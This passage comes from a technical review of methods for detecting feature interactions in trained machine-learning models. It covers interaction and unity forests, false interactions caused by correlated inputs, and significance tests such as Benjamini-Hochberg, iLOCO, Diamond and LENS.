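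The increase in error from shuffling both features can't by itself show whether they interact. For a model that perfectly predicts a·x1 + b·x2, where the features are independent and each is −1 or 1 equally often, shuffling both raises the mean squared error by 2a² + 2b², although they don't interact. Shuffling them separately raises it by 2a² and 2b², so subtracting these increases from the joint one correctly gives 0. For x1·x2, shuffling both features or either one alone raises the error by 2, so the same subtraction gives −2.

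The score that makes this subtraction did best of the three. When Wright and colleagues doubled the effect of the interacting SNPs, this score often detected the pair in the "interaction only" pattern and rarely flagged the pair that didn't interact. But when they doubled the main effects of the other five SNPs instead, all three scores almost never detected the interaction.

### Forests that look beyond one split

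If greedy splitting is the problem, one solution is to split on two features at once. *Interaction Forests* (Hornung and Boulesteix, 2021) introduces a forest that does this. For exclusive-or, a single split can separate the rows where x1 and x2 are equal from the rest.

The method scores quantitative and qualitative interactions separately, which makes the results easier to interpret than a single number. An interaction is quantitative if the strength of one feature's effect depends on the other feature, and qualitative if the direction of the effect does, as in the crossing interactions described earlier.

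In Hornung and Boulesteix's simulations, these scores ranked the true interactions considerably better than competing methods did. On 220 real datasets, interaction forests tended to predict better than ordinary random forests. *Pure interaction effects unseen by Random Forests* (2024) found that ordinary forests fail on some interactions without main effects, and that both interaction forests and forests that choose some of their splits at random do considerably better.

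Trying every pair of features at every split would take too long, so interaction forests sample pairs. According to the R Documentation page *interactionfor {diversityForest}*, the default number of pairs sampled per split grows with the square root of the number of features. With 100 features, each split considers fewer than ten of the 4,950 pairs, so a particular pair is considered at fewer than one split in 500. Detecting a single exclusive-or pair among many features therefore still requires a large forest.

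*Unity Forests* (January 2026) keeps splits on single features but chooses the first three layers of each tree jointly. A first split on x1 can then be worthwhile because of the split on x2 that follows it. In principle, three layers are enough for exclusive-or and for the product x1·x2·x3, where only the third split reduces the variance. The default depth of three would still be too shallow for a product of four such features, because none of the first three splits reduces the variance.

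## False interactions from correlated inputs

When inputs are correlated, a detector may report an interaction that is absent from the process that generated the data. This can happen in four ways:

- **Substitution:** the model uses a near copy of a feature in place of the feature itself, which turns a main effect into an interaction.
- **Proxy pairs:** the model moves part of a true interaction onto a near copy of one of its features.
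- **Extrapolation:** the detector queries combinations of values that never occur in the data.
- **The averaging rule:** the detector compares averages that already contain the effects of correlated features.

The right remedy depends on the cause, because some of these interactions are really in the model and others exist only in the measurement.

### Substitution

Suppose the outcome is x1² and x2 is a near copy of x1. A model that computes x1·x2 makes almost the same predictions:

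| x1 | x2 | x1² | x1·x2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | −2.1 | 4 | 4.2 |
| −1 | −0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 4 | 3.8 |

The features interact in the model, x1·x2, but not in the data-generating process, x1². Moving both features from −1 to 1 gives a mixed difference of 4 for x1·x2 and 0 for x1². A detector that reports this interaction therefore describes the model correctly.

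The more strongly two features are correlated, the less error a model adds by substituting their product for the square of one of them. If both features are standard normal with correlation ρ, a constant plus a multiple of x1·x2 can explain a share 2ρ²/(1 + ρ²) of the variance of x1². That is 90% for a correlation of 0.9 and 99% for 0.99. Replacing only part of x1² adds even less error. With a correlation of 0.9, the model 0.7·x1² + 0.3·x1·x2 has a mean squared error of only 1% of the variance of x1², so a little noise or a penalty on large weights could easily lead a learner to it.

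Substitution can also hide a true interaction, because

x1·x2 = ½x1² + ½x2² − ½(x1 − x2)²

and the last term is small when the features are nearly equal. With a correlation of 0.9, one curve for each feature can explain 99% of the variance of x1·x2. A model may then learn the curves and miss the interaction.

Gao and Sun tested how often false interactions appear when the true function is additive. They simulated 20,000 rows in which three features had main effects, and added near copies of two of those features, with a correlation of 0.9. They reported a pair only if a second model, trained on separate rows, reproduced its pattern with a strength of at least 2% of the spread of the predictions. With neural networks, they reported a false pair in 9 of 60 runs, compared with none in 60 runs on a similar design with independent features. When they lowered the minimum strength to 1%, the counts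 rose to 47 with correlated features and 7 with independent ones. For XGBoost with the lower minimum, the counts were 27 and 12.

Correlation therefore seems to produce many weak false interactions. However, the two designs place their main effects on different features, and Gao and Sun don't separate substitution from other causes.

### Proxy pairs

Suppose the true function is x1·x2, and x3 is a near copy of x1. A model might learn 0.8·x1·x2 + 0.2·x3·x2. If the features are standard normal, x2 is independent of the others, and x1 and x3 have a correlation of 0.9, this model's mean squared error is only 0.8% of the variance of the true function. But x2 and x3 are now a proxy pair, meaning that they interact in the model even though only x1 and x2 interact in the data-generating process.

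If x3 were an exact copy of x1, any two weights that add up to 1 would give the same predictions on the data. A penalty on the squared weights would then favour equal weights. Tree ensembles can also spread the interaction across x1 and x3. After a split on x2, the next split can use either input, and in a small group of rows x3 sometimes gives the better split by chance.

Gao and Sun tested this in a design called Pair-corr. It has one true interaction, between features A and B, along with small main effects and noisy copies A′ and B′, each with a correlation of 0.9 to its original. The pairs (A, B′), (A′, B) and (A′, B′) are proxies and count as false. The table shows averages over 20 runs with 50 features:

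| Method | Model | Pairs reported | Share that are false | Runs that find the true pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replication in a second model | XGBoost | 3.0 | 67% | 100% |
| Replication in a second model | Neural network | 1.1 | 3% | 100% |
| Knockoff test | XGBoost | 2.0 | 35% | 55% |
| Knockoff test | Neural network | 0.6 | 12% | 20% |
| FAST | Boosted additive model | 8.9 | 48% | 100% |
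| H² with refitted models | XGBoost | 87.4 | 99% | 100% |

With XGBoost, the replication method returned the true pair and two proxies in 19 of 20 runs. The proxies were probably the pairs with only one copied feature, since A·B′ can explain 81% of the variance of A·B, while A′·B′ can explain only 66%. With the neural network, the method returned only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs, which covered three different feature counts. The knockoff test returned a lower share of false pairs than the replication method did with XGBoost, but it often missed the true pair.

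A minimum-strength cutoff can't separate a proxy from a true interaction that is equally weak. The XGBoost proxies had about a seventh of the true pair's strength, and raising the cutoff from 2% to 10% of the spread of predictions reduced the false share to 3%. But on the F1 to F10 benchmark, the 10% cutoff discarded 84% of the true pairs with a strength above 2%.

The network had apparently learned the proxies too, but more weakly than XGBoost did. Halving the minimum strength raised the network's share of false interactions from 3% to 36%.

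### Extrapolation

If features are correlated, many of the combinations that partial dependence queries never occur. Suppose two yes/no features are always equal, and the outcome is 0 when both are 0 and 2 when both are 1. Three models fit these data perfectly:

| x1 | x2 | In the data? | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | No | 1 | 0 | 2 |
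| 0 | 1 | No | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mixed difference | | | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The data don't determine which model is right. An interaction in model B or C is a property of that model, but only at inputs absent from its training data, and it provides no evidence about the data-generating process.

The same problem arises when features are only roughly equal. In an example from *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, 200 points lie along the line x2 = x1 between 0 and 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.05 added to each feature. Nearly all rows with x1 near 0.3 have x2 between about 0.16 and 0.44. The partial dependence at x1 = 0.3 averages the model's predictions over the whole range of x2, so about 70% of the queries fall outside that band.

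A small decision tree shows how this can create an interaction from a single straight line. Let the outcome be x1, evenly distributed between 0 and 1, and let x2 be equal to x1 in every row. The tree splits on x1 at 0.5, then on x2 at 0.25 in the lower half and at 0.75 in the upper half:

| | x2 below 0.25 | x2 from 0.25 to 0.75 | x2 above 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1 below 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 (no data) |
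| x1 above 0.5 | 0.625 (no data) | 0.625 | 0.875 |

Every prediction on the data is within 0.125 of the truth. But moving x1 from the lower row to the upper one adds 0.5, 0.25 or 0.5 to the prediction, depending on x2, so the features interact in the model. If we weight the cells as partial dependence does, H² is 1/12, about 0.08.

Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021), in *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*, studied how random forests and neural networks behave away from their training data. In a 2019 version of the paper, the outcome was x1 plus noise, and x2 was strongly correlated with x1 but had no effect. The ICE curves of both kinds of model matched the true relationship reasonably well near the data. Farther away, the forests' predictions also depended on x2, because many leaves were local averages based on x2. The standard deviation of predictions across 100 neural networks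 also increased sharply away from the data.

Hooker and colleagues also tested permutation importance, which measures how much a model's error rises when a feature's values are shuffled between rows. They used a linear simulation with ten features, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. The forests and networks ranked both correlated features too high, but linear models didn't, because they extrapolate along a straight line. These experiments tested single features rather than interaction scores, but the H-statistic also evaluates the model on unrealistic combinations of feature values, so it can make the same errors.

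Inglis and colleagues tested the H-statistic on correlated inputs. They used Friedman's benchmark function, in which x4 and x5 have separate linear effects, and replaced x5 with 0.3·x5 + 0.7·x4, which gave the two inputs a correlation of about 0.92. They then measured a moderate interaction between x4 and x5 in a random forest, even though they used the unnormalized version of H.

The true effects are straight lines, so this false interaction can't come from a curved effect, and extrapolation is the likelier explanation. The evidence is limited to one simulated dataset, and the result is shown as a shaded square in a heatmap, without a number. Inglis and colleagues also found faint false interactions when the inputs were uncorrelated. They attribute these to a forest's inability to predict values outside the range of its training outcomes.

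### The averaging rule

An obvious way to avoid unrealistic combinations is to average only over rows that resemble the value being tested. For two features, the choice is between these averages:

- The marginal average at x1 = a, which partial dependence uses, is the mean of f(a, x2) over the x2 values of all rows.
- The conditional average at x1 = a is the mean of f(a, x2) over the x2 values of rows where x1 is close to a.

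(The names are easy to confuse, because a plot of the conditional average is often called a marginal plot.)

Conditional averages stay close to the data, but they mix the effects of correlated features. Take the additive model f = x1 + x2 with standard normal features and a correlation of 0.9. Rows with x1 = 1 have an average x2 of 0.9, so the conditional average at x1 = 1 is 1.9:

| At x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 | Effect of x1 | Effect of x2 | Joint effect | Joint minus single effects |
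| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal averages | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional averages | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2 | −1.8 |

In general, the conditional effects are 1.9·x1 and 1.9·x2, so the joint effect minus the single effects is

(x1 + x2) − 1.9·x1 − 1.9·x2 = −0.9·(x1 + x2)

Computing H² with conditional averages gives 0.81 when the inputs have a correlation of 0.9, even though the model has no interaction. For this model, H² computed this way equals ρ² for any correlation ρ. Shapley interaction values have the same problem if they use conditional averages.

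The leftover −0.9·(x1 + x2) is additive, so its mixed difference is zero. With only two features, we can avoid the error by taking mixed differences of the joint surface instead of subtracting single effects.

Conditional averages can show an interaction between two features that the model ignores if it uses a third feature that depends on both. Suppose a model prices rooms by floor area alone, and the data also contain length and width. Given the length and width, the conditional average of the prediction depends on their product, which has a nonzero mixed difference. This interaction comes from how area relates to length and width in real rooms, since the model uses neither. Partial dependence on length and width is correctly flat, although computing it requires evaluating the model on impossible rooms whose area doesn't match their dimensions.

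### What the remedies fix

None of the common remedies solves all four problems by itself:

| Remedy | Substitution | Proxy pairs | Extrapolation | Averaging rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALE | Still reports the pair | Still reports the pair | Reduces it | Avoids it |
| Conditional sampling | Still reports the pair | Still reports the pair | Reduces it | Can cause it |
| Restricting queries to the data | Still reports the pair | Still reports the pair | Reduces it | Can cause it |
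| Grouping correlated features | Makes it a main effect of the group | Merges it with the true pair | Reduces it within the group | Avoids it within the group |
| Refitting without the interaction | Tests whether the data need it | Tests which pair the data need | Avoids it | Avoids it |

Second-order ALE adds up mixed differences, which are all zero for x1 + x2, so the averaging problem can't arise. In the decision-tree example, intervals of width 0.1 also give zero everywhere, because the rows lie on the diagonal and only one feature affects the prediction near any of them. This result depends on using narrow intervals. With only two intervals per feature, the lower cell stretches from 0 to 0.5 on both features, and its mixed difference is −0.25.

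ALE can't remove a substituted product, because the interaction is present right next to the data. For x1·x2, the mixed difference in every cell is the cell's area, whatever the correlation. With standard normal features and a correlation of 0.9, removing the ALE main effects leaves the surface

x1·x2 − 0.45·x1² − 0.45·x2²

This is 0.1 at (1, 1) and −1.9 at (1, −1). Its root mean square over the data is 1 − ρ², or 0.19, compared with 1 for independent features. ALE therefore shows only a weak interaction between the pair, because most rows are close to the diagonal, where a sum of two single-feature curves nearly matches the model. H² is 1 for this model because both partial dependence curves are flat.

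Inglis and colleagues suggest replacing partial dependence with ALE in the H-statistic, but they did not test it.

Heiß and colleagues tested SAILS, which uses the slopes from ALE, on correlated features. They reran their nine-feature simulation with an irrelevant feature, x7, that had a correlation of about 0.85 with x1 and about 0.80 with x4, which does interact with x1. SAILS again detected the true partners and correctly classified x7 as non-interacting.

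This test used the true function instead of a fitted model. The function doesn't contain x7, so neither substitution nor a proxy was possible. The result shows that the measurement can work with correlated inputs, but not that a trained model would be free of false interactions. When Heiß and colleagues fitted a support vector machine to the correlated data, it reached an R² of 0.82 on new rows, close to the maximum of 0.83. But SAILS often flagged every feature in this kind of model, even without correlation.

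**Conditional sampling** draws new values for a feature that are plausible given the other features, instead of shuffling it freely. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, begin with a common method, which predicts the feature from the others, shuffles the prediction errors between rows and adds them back to the predictions. Their example has two features that lie between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.95. The new points stay closer to the data than freely shuffled ones, but some still fall outside the possible range.

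They therefore use ranks to convert each feature to a normal distribution before shuffling the errors, then convert it back. The new points have the same distribution as the data if the converted features are jointly normal. They also propose a version based on knockoffs and another based on the ALE design.

Borgonovo and colleagues developed these methods for feature importance. Interactions are harder because a mixed difference requires four realistic inputs. Suppose a row has the values a and b, and we draw a′ to be realistic with b, and b′ to be realistic with a. The pair a′ and b′ may still be unrealistic. With standard normal features and a correlation of 0.9, the typical gap between a′ and b′ is about 1.6 times the typical gap in a real row.

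Hooker and colleagues suggest marking the part of each ICE curve that lies within a realistic range. Finding that range requires an estimate of how the features depend on each other. They warn against averaging only the realistic parts, since this could attribute the effect of x2 to x1. The result would be a conditional average, which had a slope of 1.9 in the earlier example.

A method from 2007 avoids false interactions by fitting all the main effects and interactions together, giving the most weight to inputs that are common in the data. For the function x1·x2, where x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.9, the method would assign about 99% of the variance to main effects. But it needs an estimate of the features' joint distribution, which is unlikely to be accurate when there are many features.

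If a model's output changes sharply at a threshold that no row comes near, making only small changes to the rows in the data won't reveal it. That threshold could matter later if the model is used on a population in which the features are less correlated.

If x1 and x2 are near copies, we can group them as one feature and always change them together. A substituted product then becomes a main effect of the group. If x3 is a proxy for x1, grouping those two gives a single interaction between the group and x2. Grouping removes the false pair, but it doesn't identify which member of the group is responsible, and it hides any real interaction between members.

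**Refitting.** Additive Groves tests a suspected interaction by training another model without it and comparing the errors, which requires no unrealistic inputs. If the original model learned x1·x2 in place of a curve for x1, a model with only the curve would fit just as well, showing that the interaction is unnecessary. But if the true function is x1·x2 and the inputs have a correlation of 0.9, removing the interaction increases the error by only about 1% of the function's variance, because a curve for each input can reproduce the rest. Detecting this small difference may take a lot of data.

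Proxies can also compensate for a missing true pair. In the example with x1, x2 and x3, a model can explain all of the interaction's variance when the proxy (x3, x2) is forbidden, and still 81% when the true pair (x1, x2) is forbidden, because it can use x3·x2 instead. If x3 were an exact copy of x1, forbidding either pair alone would have no effect, so testing pairs one at a time would miss the interaction completely. Hooker and colleagues found the same compensation for importance scores. The most reliable check they know is to remove or shuffle correlated features together and then train a new model.

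Refitting can change conclusions on real data too. Hooker and colleagues predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature looked important when they shuffled it and used the original forest, but quite unimportant when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data. The first result depends on how the original forest uses temperature, while the second measures how much worse a new forest predicts without it.

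### Error or fact about the model

Whether a reproducible proxy pair counts as an error depends on what the detector is supposed to find. Gao and Sun define an interaction as real if the same learning algorithm finds it again in independent data, at a strength that matters. By this definition, all three pairs reported for XGBoost in Pair-corr are correct, including the two proxies. But Gao and Sun score lists against the function that generated the data, so they count the two proxies as false, an error rate of 67%.

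The argument for reporting proxy interactions is that they affect predictions. Suppose the risk of default depends on an applicant's income and debt, and a credit model also uses the average income of the neighbourhood. If the model has learned a proxy interaction between neighbourhood income and debt, the same increase in debt can raise the predicted risk by different amounts for two applicants with equal incomes, one of whom lives in a richer neighbourhood. An auditor who removed this interaction from the list would miss the difference in treatment.

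But people often read a list of interactions as a description of the world. An economist who concluded from this model that neighbourhood income changes the effect of debt on default would be wrong. Reproducing the result by training a second model with the same algorithm wouldn't correct the mistake, because both models can divide the interaction between the same features. They can also extrapolate in the same way, so interactions may be reproducible even at inputs that never occur.

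Both arguments are sound, but they concern different claims. Reporting the proxy describes the credit model correctly but misidentifies the causes of default. The difference between XGBoost and the neural network in Pair-corr supports this view, because the data came from the same process and only the learning algorithm changed.

Gao and Sun suggest that using a different kind of model for the second fit would probably remove the proxies, though it might also remove true interactions that only one kind of model can learn. They have not tested this.

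## Deciding which detected interactions are real

Detectors give nearly every pair of features in a trained model a score above zero, even when the data contain no interactions, because the model also fits noise. Suppose the outcome is the sum of two yes/no features plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a model predicts the average outcome for each of the four combinations. With 100 rows per combination, each average has a standard error of 0.1. The mixed difference combines all four averages, so its standard error is 0.2, and the model will typically show an interaction of about that size although the true one is zero. With 50 features there are 1,225 pairs, and if the errors across pairs were independent, the largest false mixed difference would be about 0.7.

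Scores such as the interaction energy square these errors, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. Gao and Sun show that a pair's expected energy equals the energy of the average pattern the algorithm learns plus the variance of the pattern across training samples. This variance keeps the score above zero even when the average pattern is flat.

H has no agreed cutoff because the value it takes when there are no interactions depends on the number of rows, the noise, the algorithm and the correlations among the features. Friedman and Popescu point out that a user has to know this value to interpret H. An H of 0.1 could be strong evidence of an interaction in one model and noise in another.

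### Four senses of "real"

An interaction can be real in several senses, and a test usually covers only one of them:

- It is present in the model, so the mixed difference of the model's predictions is not always zero.
- It is linked to the outcome, because the process that generated the data combines the two features non-additively.
- It is useful for prediction, because a model that can't use it makes larger errors on new data.
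- The same algorithm learns it again from new data.

An interaction learned from noise is present in the model but not linked to the outcome. An interaction between two strongly correlated features can be linked to the outcome but barely improve prediction. An algorithm may also learn an interaction between the same two proxy features from every new dataset.

### P-values for many pairs

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, such as "these two features do not interact". The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Among 1,225 pairs that don't interact, about 61 would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance.

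Corrections for multiple tests usually limit the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false entries in the reported list. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one at rank r a limit of 0.05 × r/m. It finds the last rank at which the p-value is within its limit, and keeps every pair up to that rank. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure works the same way but divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. For five pairs, the divisor is 2.28:

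| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Benjamini–Yekutieli limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.0044 |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.0088 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.0131 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.0175 |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.050 | 0.0219 |

Benjamini–Hochberg keeps three pairs, including the one at rank 2, even though its p-value is above the limit for that rank. Benjamini–Yekutieli keeps one. As Chen and colleagues explain, Benjamini–Hochberg requires the p-values to be independent or positively dependent, while Benjamini–Yekutieli allows any dependence. The stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli is often safer for interactions, because all the scores come from the same model and one odd training run can affect many of them.

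### Refitting on data without interactions

Friedman and Popescu's null hypothesis is that the true function contains no interactions at all. They estimate what H would be in that case by creating artificial data:

1. Fit an additive model to the original data, for example with trees that split only once.
2. Shuffle the additive model's errors between rows and add them to its predictions. This gives new outcomes for the original inputs.
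3. Train the full model on the new outcomes with the original settings, and compute H.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and compare the original H with the artificial values.

For a yes/no outcome, step 2 instead draws each outcome at random, using the probability that the additive model predicts.

The inputs don't change, so their correlations don't either. If an algorithm tends to learn x1·x2 in place of x1², it can do the same on the artificial data, so the comparison accounts for this tendency. The method assumes that the additive model is accurate when the null hypothesis is true, and that the errors have the same distribution in every row. The null hypothesis also excludes all interactions, so a low p-value for one pair shows only that its H is higher than it would be if no features interacted. A strong interaction elsewhere could have raised it.

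Friedman and Popescu also try to prevent false interactions during training. When they grow a tree, they multiply a split's estimated benefit by a factor above 1 if the path already uses the split's feature. This makes a near copy of that feature less likely to join the same path. They recommend the largest factor that doesn't reduce accuracy. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) warns that a rule with several features may reflect only the main effects of correlated features.

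The main drawback of refitting is the computation it requires. A p-value based on ranks can't be lower than 1/(B + 1) after B refits, even if the original H exceeds every artificial value. Friedman and Popescu used ten refits in their example, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/11, or about 0.09. They instead reported how far each H exceeded the average of the artificial values, along with the standard deviation of those values.

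Gao and Sun work out how many refits a proper test would need. For 1,225 pairs, the Benjamini–Yekutieli divisor is about 7.69. To keep three pairs at level 0.05, their p-values must be no higher than

0.05 × 3 / (1,225 × 7.69) ≈ 0.000016

so B + 1 must be at least 1/0.000016, or about 63,000. At seven seconds per refit, this takes about five days. Benjamini–Hochberg would need about 8,200 refits, or 16 hours.

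Gao and Sun ran the test with 100 refits per dataset, and the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure kept no pair in any of 440 runs. They then assumed that the artificial values of H² were normally distributed, which allows much smaller p-values. On data with three true interactions, this version reported 74 pairs on average, and 96% of each list was false. Most of the false pairs joined two irrelevant features, whose H² varies widely between fits. The refits work with any score, so the interaction energy might do better than H², but Gao and Sun did not try it.

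### Testing a random forest without refits

In *Formal Hypothesis Tests for Additive Structure in Random Forests*, Mentch and Hooker (2014) avoid refits by estimating the uncertainty of a forest's predictions while growing it. Each tree uses a random subsample of the rows. If the subsamples are small enough relative to the dataset, the forest's predictions are approximately normally distributed.

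The test evaluates the forest on a grid of N1 values of x1 and N2 values of x2. It subtracts the row and column averages from each prediction, then adds back the overall average. The null hypothesis is that the expected remainder is zero at every grid point. The test statistic is the sum of the squares and products of the remainders, weighted by the inverse of their estimated covariance matrix. It has a chi-square distribution with (N1 − 1)·(N2 − 1) degrees of freedom under the null hypothesis.

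On a 2 by 2 grid, every remainder is a quarter of the mixed difference, with a plus or minus sign, and the statistic is simply

(mixed difference ÷ its standard error)²

If the mixed difference is 2 and its standard error is 0.5, the statistic is 16 and the p-value is about 0.00006.

When the model has other features, the grid gets a third dimension that lists their values, and the test calculates the remainders separately for each set of values. The test can therefore detect the interaction of x1 and x2 in x1·x2·x3, which disappears from partial dependence when x3 is −1 and 1 equally often.

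Large grids are a problem, however, because they have large covariance matrices. A grid with five values for each of three features has 125 points, and its covariance matrix has 7,875 distinct entries. If the forest has too few trees, the test overestimates the variance and misses interactions. Mentch and Hooker therefore use random projection, which combines the remainders into a smaller number of random mixtures before testing. *Bridging Breiman's Brook* (2021) describes this as a remedy for unstable variance estimates.

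Mentch and Hooker aim to find interactions that are linked to the outcome. But the normal distribution is centred on the forest's expected prediction, which can differ from the true function, so a systematic error could look like an interaction. For example, the three-leaf tree described earlier turns the additive function a·x1 + b·x2 into one with a product term, whichever rows it is trained on.

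### Testing the mixed difference row by row

*Understanding Learned Models by Identifying Important Features at the Right Resolution* (Lee, Sood and Craven, 2018) gives a test for interactions that works on any trained model. For each row, the method perturbs x1 alone, x2 alone and then both, by shuffling their values or setting them to zero. It records each change in the output on the scale where the model adds effects, such as log-odds. The mixed difference is the joint change minus the sum of the two separate changes. The null hypothesis is that the median mixed difference across rows is zero. The method tests this with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by absolute size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones.

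This test doesn't use the outcomes, so it can only show that an interaction is present in the model. It can also miss an interaction if the median gap is zero, as in the x1·x2·x3 example, where the gaps are equally often positive and negative. A low p-value depends on how consistent an interaction is, rather than how large. If the gap is 0.001 in each of 100 rows, the p-value is about 10⁻³⁰, though the effect may be too small to matter.

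To limit the number of pairs to test, Lee and colleagues first select important features. They arrange the features in a hierarchy, such as all diagnoses, then diseases of the oesophagus, then a specific diagnosis. They test whether perturbing a group increases the model's error on held-out rows, and test its subgroups only if it does. A hierarchical version of Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate for these features and groups. They then test interactions between the selected features, using an ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The guarantee from the first stage doesn't extend to these interactions.

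In simulations with 500 yes/no features and 50 interactions, the average share of false interactions stayed at or below the 5% target. The test detected 13% of the interactions with 32 test rows, 84% with 1,024 and 95% with 16,384. But Lee and colleagues simulated the models' predictions by adding independent random noise to the true function instead of training models, so the simulated models had none of the stable false interactions that real models learn from their training data.

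They also applied the test to random forests that predict three kinds of eye disease from the genes of 65 strains of herpes virus. Of 1,686 candidate pairs, only one passed at an FDR of 10%.

### iLOCO

To find interactions that are useful for prediction, Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, train models without the features. Let Δ1 be the increase in error on new data when a model has to do without x1, Δ2 the increase without x2, and Δ12 the increase without both. The score is

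iLOCO = Δ1 + Δ2 − Δ12

and the null hypothesis is that it is zero. Here are some values for standard normal features, when the error is the mean squared error and every model predicts as well as possible:

| True function | Correlation | Δ1 | Δ2 | Δ12 | iLOCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1 + x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| x1·x2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x1 + x2 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 3.8 | −3.42 |
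| x1·x2 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.81 | −1.43 |
| x1 + x2 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |

With independent features, the score is correctly 0 for the sum and 1 for the product. If the features are strongly correlated, the score becomes negative. Losing one does little harm because the other makes up for it, but losing both does much more. Little and colleagues treat a strongly negative score as a useful sign that two features are both important and correlated. Measures that remove one feature at a time tend to overlook such features.

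The table shows that a negative score doesn't rule out an interaction. For x1·x2, the score is 1 − 3ρ² at correlation ρ, so it is zero when ρ is about ±0.58 and negative when the correlation is stronger. A positive score doesn't prove an interaction either. When x1 and x2 are negatively correlated, they partly cancel in the sum, so the additive function gets a positive score.

Little and colleagues calculate confidence intervals in two ways. iLOCO-Split trains the models on one part of the data and evaluates them on the rest. Each test row gives one value of the score, and the interval is calculated from the average and spread of these values. Testing all pairs of 50 features this way requires training 1,276 models. iLOCO-MP instead trains thousands of small models on random subsets of the rows and features, called minipatches. To predict without x1, it averages the small models that never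 used x1, so it needs no further training.

In simulations, 90% intervals contained the true score about 90% of the time or slightly more, but the splitting version had trouble with small samples. With 500 rows and a three-way interaction but no two-way ones, it still ranked the pair x1 and x2 highest about a quarter of the time.

Interaction scores can be hard to interpret. In a dataset of car ratings, for example, one of the strongest interactions was between "4 doors" and "5 or more doors". No car can be in both categories, so the data can't show what the two do together. Categories that exclude each other are negatively correlated, which may explain the positive score.

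### Diamond

Diamond, the knockoff test in the earlier comparison on correlated features, controls the FDR without p-values. Chen and colleagues give each feature a knockoff, a synthetic copy that has the same correlations with the other features but adds no information about the outcome. Any interaction that involves a knockoff must be false, so high scores for such pairs show how often false pairs score highly. The method has four steps:

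1. Generate the knockoffs and train a model on the original features and knockoffs together.
2. Score every pair, leaving out those that join a feature to its own knockoff. With 30 features there are 1,740 pairs, of which 435 contain only original features.
3. Subtract the part of each score that the importance of the two individual features can explain.
4. Choose the lowest cutoff at which the estimated share of false pairs is within the target.

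The null hypothesis for a pair of features is that the pair adds no information about the outcome once the true interactions are known, so Diamond looks for interactions that are linked to the outcome.

Step 3 is necessary because many detectors give high scores to pairs of important features even if the two features don't interact. Knockoffs have no main effects, so pairs that contain them would score lower, making the original pairs look as if they interact. Chen and colleagues fit a generalized additive model that predicts the pair scores from the single-feature scores, and keep the residuals. Without this step, the FDR exceeded its target in their simulations.

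Step 4 estimates the number of false pairs above a cutoff as

(pairs with at least one knockoff) − 2 × (pairs with two knockoffs)

Suppose the cutoff leaves 20 pairs of original features, four pairs with one knockoff and one pair with two. For two irrelevant features, the four possible combinations of originals and knockoffs are equally likely to score highly. The pair with two knockoffs therefore suggests that one of the 20 original pairs is false, and that two of the four pairs with one knockoff also come from irrelevant features. The other two presumably join a relevant feature to a knockoff, which suggests that two more of the original pairs are false because they join a relevant feature to an irrelevant one. The estimate is three false pairs out of 20, or 15%.

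This count leaves out pairs of relevant features that don't interact, because no knockoff pair resembles them. Diamond has to rely on step 3 to give these pairs low scores.

Chen and colleagues tested Diamond on the functions F1 to F10 with 30 features, 20,000 rows and a target FDR of 20%. It met the target with every type of model they tried, including multilayer perceptrons, transformers and boosted trees. Permutation p-values with either the Benjamini–Hochberg or the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction did not. Diamond found fewer true pairs with a convolutional network, which is badly suited to tables of data, but still met the target.

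The Diamond paper concludes that the method works even with invalid knockoffs, because it still met the target when the knockoffs were made by shuffling each column separately. I don't think this test supports that conclusion, because the simulated features are independent, and shuffling independent features produces valid knockoffs. A fair test would need correlated features, because shuffling them destroys the correlations that knockoffs are supposed to keep.

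On the fruit fly data that Basu and colleagues used for iterative random forests, three of Diamond's top five pairs were known physical interactions when the model was a multilayer perceptron or a tree ensemble. All five were known interactions when the model was a transformer. Chen and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining pairs arise indirectly, since two proteins that each interact with a third can appear to interact with each other. Diamond can't distinguish these indirect interactions from direct ones.

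### LENS

LENS is the replication method that Gao and Sun used in the earlier comparison on correlated features. It works in four steps:

1. Split the data into three parts. Train a discovery model on one and a confirmation model on another, using the same algorithm.
2. For every pair, compute the discovery model's partial dependence surface on a grid and remove the main effects. The root mean square of what remains is the strength of the interaction.
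3. Do the same with the confirmation model, averaging over the rows in the third part of the data, and calculate how much of the discovery pattern it reproduces.
4. Test whether the reproduced strength is above a minimum, and apply the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction to all pairs.

The replication ratio in step 3 is

average of (discovery value × confirmation value) ÷ average of (discovery value)²

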